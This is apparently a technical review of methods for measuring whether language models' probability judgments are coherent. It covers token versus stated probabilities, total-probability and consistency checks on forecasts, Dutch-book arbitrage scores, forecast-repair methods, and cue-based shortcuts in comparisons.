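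*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) made the early case for comparing a model's answers with its token probabilities. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or ask the model which word should come next. Across six models and four tasks, token probabilities nearly always did as well as the model's answers or better. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from simply predicting the next word. A wrong answer was therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. The method was already getting harder to use when the paper was accepted. Two days earlier, OpenAI had stopped letting researchers look up the probability of a token of their choice in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

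The models in that study are long out of date, and its tasks were about language, where the probability of a word is close to what we want to measure. Questions about the world are different, because a token probability measures how likely a particular wording is rather than how likely the claim is to be true. "Unemployment has fallen" may be true and still be an unlikely sentence, since there are many other ways to say it. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) also points out that multiplying the token probabilities of a whole sentence penalizes longer sentences.

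Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and measured the probability of the same words in two contexts. The probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They also compared token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words, to see which better matches how often the answers are right. Changing the context for the token measurement changed the difference between the two methods by 0.29 on a standard measure of calibration error, almost as much as the difference itself, which was 0.30. It also reversed which method was better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

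In other comparisons, the two methods differed, though not always by much. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities that a model stated for its own choices didn't match the choices it later made. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), the two methods gave similar trends, but one fitted coefficient for GPT-5.2 was about 1.06 with stated probabilities and 0.80 with token probabilities.

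Taking the direct judgment from token probabilities and the levels from stated answers would be a mistake, because the difference in method could create the whole gap. For current models, using stated answers for both is the sensible default. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the model's other answers. In weak models it had much less. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", a researcher can also ask it 50 times and use the share of "yes" answers, which needs no special access to the model.

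### Total probability in seven models

Potash's study puts most of these rules into practice. It asks whether a model's direct probability for an event, P(X), equals the one implied by its other answers:

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X | z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X | z₂) + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the possible states of something the model has to infer, and P(X | z₁) is the probability of X if z₁ is the true state. The safety organization LawZero wants to train a forecasting system to be consistent in this way, and Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already are.

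One item concerns a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it, and each is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The model sees the sources' track records and current reports. Given this information, one of the sources, the Gazette, has a 25.8% chance of being careful and a 74.2% chance of being careless. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call.

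Other items asked the model to diagnose a faulty pump from an inspection log, or to judge a claim that was true only if every one of its several parts was true. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only phrases such as "usually". Another set tested a similar rule about cause and effect. Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so each question had a correct answer, which made it possible to measure coherence and accuracy separately.

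The gap is the difference between the two answers in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a model says directly that the plant has a 40% chance of closing, but its other answers imply 30.7%, the log-odds are −0.41 and −0.81 and the gap is 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Near 0% or 100%, the same gap is far fewer points, because a move from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as one from 33% to 50%.

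Each of the seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, but each item requires many prompts, so the comparison rests on 95 items, only 90 of which test total probability. Potash is the sole author, and no other group has repeated the study, though doing so would be cheap because the code and data are public and the model fees came to a little over $200. The items are self-contained puzzles about invented people and places, so the results don't measure how coherent the models are about things they have to remember, such as unemployment rates.

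### Splitting the gap into noise and persistent disagreement

Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". These repetitions make it possible to estimate how much of the gap is noise.

Suppose that item i has a true gap, μᵢ, that rewording doesn't change. Wording k adds an error, eᵢₖ, that averages zero and has variance σ². The observed gap is then

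rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

The three observed gaps for an item contain the same μᵢ, so they can differ only because of the errors. The variance of each item's three gaps, averaged over all items, therefore estimates σ², where σ is the *rewording noise*.

Next, take the mean of the three gaps for each item. Some of the noise cancels, but the mean still has an error with variance σ²/3. Squaring the mean turns that leftover error into something positive whichever way it pointed, so on average the squared mean equals μᵢ² + σ²/3. To estimate the persistent part, we subtract the excess:

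persistent disagreement = √(average squared mean − σ²/3)

If the result under the square root is negative, it counts as zero.

In the first wording of an invented item about the factory, the model gives a 40% chance that the factory loses its contract, an 80% chance that it closes if it loses the contract, and a 30% chance that it closes if it doesn't. The derived probability of closure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%, but the model's direct answer is 60%. The other two wordings give slightly different numbers.

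| Wording | Direct | Derived | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the probability that… | 60% | 50% | 0.41 |
| How likely is it that… | 57% | 52% | 0.20 |
| Estimate the probability that… | 62% | 47% | 0.61 |

The mean gap is 0.41, and its square is 0.165. The three gaps have a variance of 0.042, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Subtracting a third of the variance, 0.014, from the squared mean leaves 0.151. The square root of that is 0.39, so nearly all of the gap is persistent.

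Suppose a second item has gaps of 0.41, 0.20 and −0.61. Their average absolute size is the same as before, but their signed mean is zero and their variance is 0.29. The subtraction therefore gives a negative number, so the persistent part is set to zero. The model's answers are unstable, but they provide no evidence of a lasting contradiction.

With real data, researchers have to average over items before subtracting. If they did the calculation item by item and replaced each negative result with zero, the errors would no longer cancel, and a model that was only noisy would appear to contradict itself. The method also works for quantities other than probabilities, such as gaps measured in percentage points of unemployment, and with more wordings, in which case the number of wordings replaces the 3.

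These are Potash's results in log-odds. The mean gap ignores signs and uses one wording of each item.

| Model | Mean gap | Noise | Persistent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
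| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with mean gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The difference between them could easily be due to chance.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean gap and about the same noise, but Gemini's persistent part is more than twice as large. It accounts for about a quarter of the variance in Gemini's gaps and about 4% in GLM's. If these estimates are right, asking GLM several times and averaging would remove most of its incoherence, while Gemini's averaged answers would still contradict each other. But the intervals overlap a good deal, so the comparison illustrates why the split matters but doesn't firmly rank the two models. The tie between their mean gaps also depends on the scale. In percentage points, GLM's mean gap is 4.9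 and Gemini's is 3.5. Gemini also gives the most answers of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds, so Potash had to replace them with 0.01 and 0.99. With 0.001 and 0.999 instead, Gemini's mean gap rises to 0.37.

The intervals are wide because the noise estimates come from only 57 items. Adding items would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which items a model contradicts itself on. With GLM's noise of 0.53, the mean of three wordings is typically off by about 0.31. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 28 repetitions per item.

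"Persistent" also means only that the gap appeared with all three of these wordings. They are nearly synonyms, so the gap could still disappear if the question were asked in a very different way. Because Potash asked each wording only once, the noise figure combines the effect of wording with the model's ordinary randomness.

As in the human surveys, a fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent gaps, because their direction mostly varies from item to item. Some models did lean one way overall, but the direction differed between models. Claude Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 above its derived ones, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 below.

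### Where the contradictions came from

The models did well on simple checks. When Potash asked for the probability of each possible state of the world, the answers nearly always added up to 1. On the pump and news-source items that stated every number, no model had a mean gap above 0.055. The gaps were largest on claims with several parts, when the evidence was in words. Gemini's mean gap there was 0.64 and Claude Haiku's was 0.80, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 on the pump diagnosis with verbal evidence. Verbal evidence alone was therefore not the main difficulty. (Gemini 3.8 Flash had itself split these claims into parts when Potash built the dataset. Mistakes at that stage could make the official answers wrong, but they shouldn't affect whether a model agrees with itself.)

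The clearest mistake was on a question about cause and effect. Technicians had charged 300 batteries either slowly or quickly, and had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older production line, which happened to last better. The question asked how likely a randomly chosen battery from either line would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735. That is the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity, 132 out of 196, and it does not adjust for most of them having come from the better line. DeepSeek's answers to the separate questions were all correct and implied 0.605.

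This looks very much like attribute substitution. DeepSeek's direct answer matches the answer to an easier question to four decimal places, even though it had all the information it needed to answer the harder one. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. But both answers were about a single item, and the models' direct and derived answers agreed closely on all the other causal questions.

### Gaps and errors

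Direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger. Within each model, the correlation between gap size and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2 to 5 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

Part of this is bound to happen, because if the direct and derived answers are 0.5 apart, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more. But even when the gap was below 0.1, the direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of that error may come from the items that used words instead of numbers, where the "correct" answer depends on the number Potash had in mind for "usually".

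Which answer was further from the truth depended on the model. The next table covers only cases with a gap above 0.5.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of derived answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

For Gemini, the derived answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases. For Claude Haiku, it was closer in only 28%. GPT-6.1 Sol had only two such cases and Claude Opus 5.5 only four, too few to draw a conclusion. DeepSeek's errors in the derived answers came mainly from wrong estimates of which state was likely, such as whether a source was careful, and less from wrong estimates of what would follow from each state. Across all cases, with large and small gaps, the derived answer was closer less than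 half the time for every model. The indirect format was more accurate in Comerford and Soll's surveys, but we can't assume the same for a language model.

Longer reasoning didn't go with more coherent answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and had larger gaps. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. Answers to the wordings that drew more reasoning were no more coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, none distinguishable from zero. However, Potash didn't deliberately vary the amount of reasoning. Grok ran at its low setting, GLM and DeepSeek ran at high, and the other four ran at medium. The differences in reasoning length between wordings may be too small to show how a model would answer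 without any reasoning.

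## Scoring contradictions across many forecasts

A researcher can check whether two forecasts about 2035 contradict each other as soon as a model makes them, but can't score their accuracy until 2035. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of these probabilities is wrong, whatever happens.

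Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems this way because, if a system becomes better than people at a task, they can no longer mark its answers one by one but can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Chess engines such as Leela Chess Zero are already far stronger than any human. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights does not change who is winning. Yet in a few positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

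Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with four checks. The probabilities that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next. By Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) must equal P(B | A) × P(A), since each is the probability that A and B both happen. The table shows how often each model's violation score was above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

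| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of these large violations, judging by how much the answers varied when the researchers repeated identical questions. GPT-4 had fewer large violations than GPT-3.5 Turbo on every check. The improvement was smallest on Bayes' rule, but that row isn't comparable with the others because its score is the square root of the discrepancy. A discrepancy of 4 percentage points is enough to reach a score of 0.2 on Bayes' rule, compared with 20 points on the negation check.

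### Why one check isn't enough

In January 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that the contradictions followed a pattern. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

Sums that added more probabilities than they subtracted, as this one does, tended to come out above zero, while sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero. People's answers show the same pattern.

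A pull towards 50% can make a model's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose the coherent answers are 20% for A, 30% for B but not A, and 50% for either, and a model moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 50%. It will answer 23%, 32% and 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 55%, which is 5 points too high. The negation check would miss this, because the answers for A and not A move from 20% and 80% to 23% and 77%, which still add up to 100%.

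Zhu and Griffiths think the pull comes from combining limited evidence about an event with a prior expectation, as in one theory of human judgment. They suggest that training a model to predict the next word could have a similar effect. A rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the evidence, fits their data about as well.

More recent models do better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5's judgments with a large set of human judgments on negation, the conjunction error in the Linda problem, and the corresponding error with "or". They concluded that GPT-5 was more coherent than people without special training.

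### Ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) expanded the method to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and 1,000 more that a model had written from news articles. The answers became known only after the tested models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to combine the questions into logically related sets, and further model calls to filter out faulty sets and pairs of unrelated questions. The forecasting models answered each question separately.

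The examples in the next table adapt one of the paper's question pairs. C stands for Canada adopting a national AI policy before 2028, and U for the United States passing a law on AI in energy management before 2028. P(U | C) is the probability of U if C happens.

| Check | Rule | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(C) + P(not C) = 1 | Will Canada fail to adopt a policy before 2028? |
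| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | Will Canada have a national AI policy by the end of 2027? |
| Consequence | If C implies D, P(C) ≤ P(D) | Will Canada adopt a policy before 2030? |
| And | P(both) is at most the smaller of P(C) and P(U), and at least P(C) + P(U) − 1 | Will both happen? |
| Or | P(either) is at least the larger of P(C) and P(U), and at most their sum | Will at least one happen? |
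| And–or | P(C) + P(U) = P(both) + P(either) | Will both happen? Will at least one? |
| But | P(either) = P(C) + P(U but not C) | Will the US pass its law without Canada adopting a policy? |
| Conditional | P(C) × P(U \| C) = P(both) | If Canada adopts a policy, will the US pass its law? |
| Chained conditional | P(C) × P(U \| C) × P(M \| both) = P(all three) | If both happen, will Mexico adopt a policy too (M)? |
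| Total probability | P(C) = P(C \| U) × P(U) + P(C \| not U) × P(not U) | If the US doesn't pass its law, will Canada adopt a policy? |

The last rule is the one Potash tested. Paleka and colleagues also suggest asking for the probability of each of two events and then asking separately which event is more likely, but they didn't run this check.

### Two ways to score a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues used two common units to compare violations of different rules, and one was money. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, and a bookmaker trades at those prices. A bettor could sell the bookmaker a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. But if the bookmaker never changed the prices, the bettor could repeat this forever, so every contradiction would be worth an infinite amount.

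The metric therefore assumes a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves an event's price from f, the model's forecast, to p earns

log p − log f if the event happens, and
log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't.

The trader chooses new prices for all the related events, aiming for the largest total profit that is guaranteed in every logically possible outcome. That profit is the score:

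V = max over new prices (min over possible outcomes (total profit))

For negation, let f be the forecast for an event and g the forecast for its opposite. The formula then simplifies to

V = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Suppose the model gives a probability of f = 0.5 that an event will happen and g = 0.6 that it won't, which add up to 110%. The trader does best by moving the prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first market (log 0.4495 − log 0.5) and gains 0.1167 on the second (log 0.4495 − log 0.4). If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. Either way the profit is about 0.010, or one cent if the unit is a dollar. Paleka and colleagues count any set of answers that scores 0.01 or more as a failure.

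The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points off from 100%, but these forecasts score 0.057, over five times as much. Like log-odds, the metric gives more weight to contradictions between forecasts near 0% or 100%.

The other score, which the paper calls frequentist, compares the contradiction with the random error that we might expect from a careful forecaster. Imagine one who estimates each probability by simulating the future n times and counting how often the event happens. The error in such an estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability. For negation, the score is

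v = |f + g − 1| / √(f(1 − f) + g(1 − g) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. With 0.5 and 0.6, this is 0.1 / √0.491 = 0.143. The cutoff is 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level, so this pair fails. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes.

Paleka and colleagues chose 400 simulations so that the two metrics would have similar cutoffs. They didn't measure how much any real model's answers vary, so a failure on either metric could be the kind of noise that Potash estimated and subtracted.

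### Do more coherent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1, several both with and without written reasoning. A positive correlation in the next table means that forecasters with fewer or smaller contradictions tended to be more accurate.

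| Check (arbitrage metric) | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist metric, the correlations for all ten checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. The correlation for the total probability check rose even more, from 0.20 to 0.77 on the questions from forecasting sites.

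These figures come from at most 14 forecasters built on eight models, so they are imprecise. A correlation of 0.62 among 14 independent forecasters would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. General ability probably explains part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test with no forecasting, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

A forecaster can also pass the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. Failures were still common, even among models that reasoned at length. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news.

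For distant events, though, there may be no better measure. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can already use to compare forecasters.

### De Finetti's theorem and the largest guaranteed profit

Checking forecasts against one rule at a time can miss contradictions. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win an election, and a model gives each of them a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The forecasts for each candidate pass the negation check because they add up to 100%, but the three chances of winning add up to 120% when they should also total 100%.

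A theorem by Bruno de Finetti covers all such cases. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. To test a whole set of forecasts, we can therefore look for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If that profit is zero, the forecasts break no rule of probability.

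Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this into a score. They list every outcome that the questions can distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The model's probability for event i is pᵢ. A bettor puts a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The *arbitrage profit* is

max over stakes (min over outcomes j (Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ))), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

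The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. In another conversation, it gave a probability of 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. This direct judgment is higher than the derived quantity, 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833, leaving a gap of 0.0334.

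The bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges, which costs (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on that bet and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it lands outside both, no bet pays anything. The bettor keeps 0.0111 in every case, a third of the gap because the stake is spread over three bets.

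The same number is easier to interpret as the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, measured by the answer that moves furthest. Here, raising the answers for both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the answer for the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, apart from rounding. Any other solution also has to move at least one answer by 0.0111 or more.

### A hundredfold spread

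Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the past 60 daily returns of a stock, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models answered a question about each event in a separate conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025.

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made them coherent, while Mistral's answers needed changes of up to about 20 points.

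Brier scores varied far less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Daily returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster would struggle to score much better than the others. Still, the rankings by Brier score and coherence nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the other models had training data from after the test dates, which may have improved their Brier scores. Remembering the outcome wouldn't invalidate the coherence score, since a model that gave the true outcome a probability of 1 would be perfectly coherent.

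GPT-OSS-120B scored better than newer and generally stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same model did badly on Jhang's character sketches when it answered each question separately. Coherence about stock returns evidently doesn't guarantee coherence about people, and Andrews and Sarkar don't claim that their ranking holds in other domains.

### What made the answers less coherent

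The rest of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B alone. Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Most of the incoherence was therefore repeatable, although repeating a question word for word doesn't show whether a contradiction would remain if the question were reworded.

The model's answers were more incoherent when the questions had more logical connections between them. To separate this effect from the number of questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions. Every set asked about single events and pairs of events, but the answers about pairs had to add up to one of the answers about single events only in the linked sets. The linked sets had a higher arbitrage profit, by 0.0010 for pairs of stocks and 0.0021 for pairs of days. The 0.0021 difference is as large as the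 model's average arbitrage profit in the main test.

Telling the model how many of the past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to count them itself, start from those proportions and then use its judgment made them much less coherent. This may be because the model had to count and adjust again in every conversation, so related answers could start from different figures. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it had a large effect. A headline may well justify changing a forecast, but the forecasts for all 14 events should then change together.

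Irrelevant remarks could raise the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when a user said that their gut feeling was "around 70%" or that they felt optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or having had coffee that morning, also made a significant difference. A number can raise the profit by pulling every answer towards it. For example, if a model moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, the probability of an event rises from 30% to 34% while that of its opposite stays at 70%, so the two add up to 104%.

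Grouping the questions reduced incoherence when the groups made the logic easy to see. Asking about an event and its opposite together lowered it, and asking all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated it. This agrees with Jhang's finding that models follow the rules better when they are shown the related questions. But pairing events with weaker logical links increased incoherence. A good score on grouped questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer users who ask them one at a time.

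### Repairing contradictory forecasts

An obvious way to fix contradictory forecasts is to adjust them until they agree. Fluri and colleagues tried this by prompting GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the rewording check.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted the numbers instead. Their system asks GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, then replaces the original answer with the price the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose. They repeated this for up to four rounds. These are their results on the news questions after the fourth round.

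| Rule used for adjustment | Failures on that rule | Average arbitrage score, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Forcing the answers to satisfy negation made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. The other two adjustments helped somewhat, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the checks they hadn't adjusted for.

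The adjusted answers may not even satisfy the rule that the adjustment is meant to enforce. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three wordings of the same question, and the system adjusts each answer using the next wording. The first answer becomes about 55% and the second about 65%, so they still disagree.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why it is hard to gain accuracy by making contradictory forecasts coherent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this adjustment improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and the adjustment makes it five percentage points too high.

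Even in that second case, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, because the other forecast improves by more than the first one worsens. Moving to the nearest coherent set of forecasts never increases the total squared error, measured against the true probabilities. But a user who asked only the first question still gets a worse forecast in this case.

To solve this, Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind each forecast. They had GPT-5.1 search the web, answer a question and several related ones, and explain its reasoning each time. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the answers and reasoning and produce revised probabilities. The training rewarded accuracy on past events, coherence, and staying close to the original forecasts. The next table shows how this and other methods changed the Brier score and two kinds of contradiction on 1,587 new questions.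 Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should total 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, no reasoning to read | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model, no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, ten answers to the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
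| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The trained model was the only method that greatly improved both accuracy and coherence. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared without the reasoning, but that gain doesn't seem to have come from resolving contradictions. The model was about as accurate without the reward for coherence, and about as accurate when it read ten answers to the same question instead of answers to related questions. Neither difference was statistically significant. The most likely explanation is that reading several lines of reasoning improves a forecast, whether or not the questions are logically linked.

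When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts agree, it removed every contradiction but became less accurate, so fewer contradictions do not necessarily mean better forecasts.

### What a total score leaves out

We can't identify the wrong answer from a total score, just as we can't from a single gap. In the stock example, the arbitrage profit is 0.0111 whether the direct judgment is too high or the narrow ranges are too low. The smallest correction changes all three answers equally because the calculation includes no information about which answers are more reliable.

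The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. If the model had answered 0.7499 for the wide range instead of 0.8167, the gap would have been −0.0334 and the profit would still have been 0.0111. To find out whether a model is answering an easier question, a researcher needs to know whether its direct judgments are too high or too low, and on which items. For example, a model that judges a range by how typical it sounds might overrate the wide range around zero and underrate the extremes. The average profit over 100 stocks wouldn't reveal that pattern, and a model with errors in random directions could get the same average.

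Even when changing the prompt changes the score, the score doesn't show how the individual forecasts changed. Andrews and Sarkar found that a user's optimistic remark made the answers less coherent, but they report only the total score. The remark might have raised every forecast a little, or it might have raised the forecasts of gains without changing the forecasts of losses. A researcher would have to compare each of the 14 answers with and without the remark to tell which happened.

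## Finding the shortcut behind a direct comparison

To test whether a model is answering an easier question when asked to compare two quantities, a researcher can try to predict its direct comparisons from its separate estimates of each quantity, and then from a suspected cue. A mismatch between the comparisons and the estimates suggests that the model answered an easier question only if the cue predicts the comparisons better than the estimates do.

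The Nile is both longer and more famous than the Danube, so a model that answers "the Nile" may have compared lengths or just picked the better-known name. Only items where the cue and the model's own numbers favor different answers can distinguish the two predictions.

### Ten quantities and twelve prompts

Lehmann and colleagues designed their study of ten small open models around this problem. They took ten kinds of quantity from Wikidata, a public database: the lengths of rivers, the heights of buildings and mountains, the populations of cities and countries, atomic numbers, the hotness of chili peppers, social media followings, stadium capacities and university enrollments. Most lists had about 1,000 entries, chosen from those people look up most. The researchers paired each entry with two random partners, one from the smaller half of its list and one from the larger half, so that some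 comparisons were close and others lopsided.

The researchers used twelve prompts for each pair. They asked which entry was larger in three wordings and which was smaller in three others, using each wording with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for each value in three wordings and kept the number to which the model had assigned the highest probability. They then calculated three scores.

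| Score | How often these two agree |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The direct answer and the truth |
| Numerical accuracy | The ranking implied by the model's figures and the truth |
| Internal consistency | The direct answer and the ranking implied by the model's figures |

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy in every model. Direct answers were barely better than chance in the smallest models and improved with size. Numerical accuracy improved less consistently with size. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked entries by their figures more accurately than some much larger models did, but they did worse when asked to compare directly.

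Two details of the method may exaggerate the disagreement. First, when a reply contained several numbers, the scoring program kept the one closest to the truth, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they were. Second, the prompts for city populations asked for a figure that included the metropolitan area, while the direct questions asked only which city had more people. A model could reasonably rank two cities differently under those definitions. The questions about rivers and mountains don't have this second problem.

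### Separating fame from size

The researchers tested three cues: order of mention, popularity as measured by page views, and how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" rather than "shortest", judging by the words that tend to appear near it in text. The last cue can be badly wrong. It ranks the 33-metre Red Fort in Delhi above the 266-metre Colonius tower in Cologne.

Fame is harder to study because it often predicts the correct answer. The more popular entry was the larger one in 61% of river pairs and 68% of country pairs. (The figure was only 24% for chemical elements, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the familiar ones.) A model that knew every river's length would therefore choose the more famous river in most pairs, and might seem to be relying on fame.

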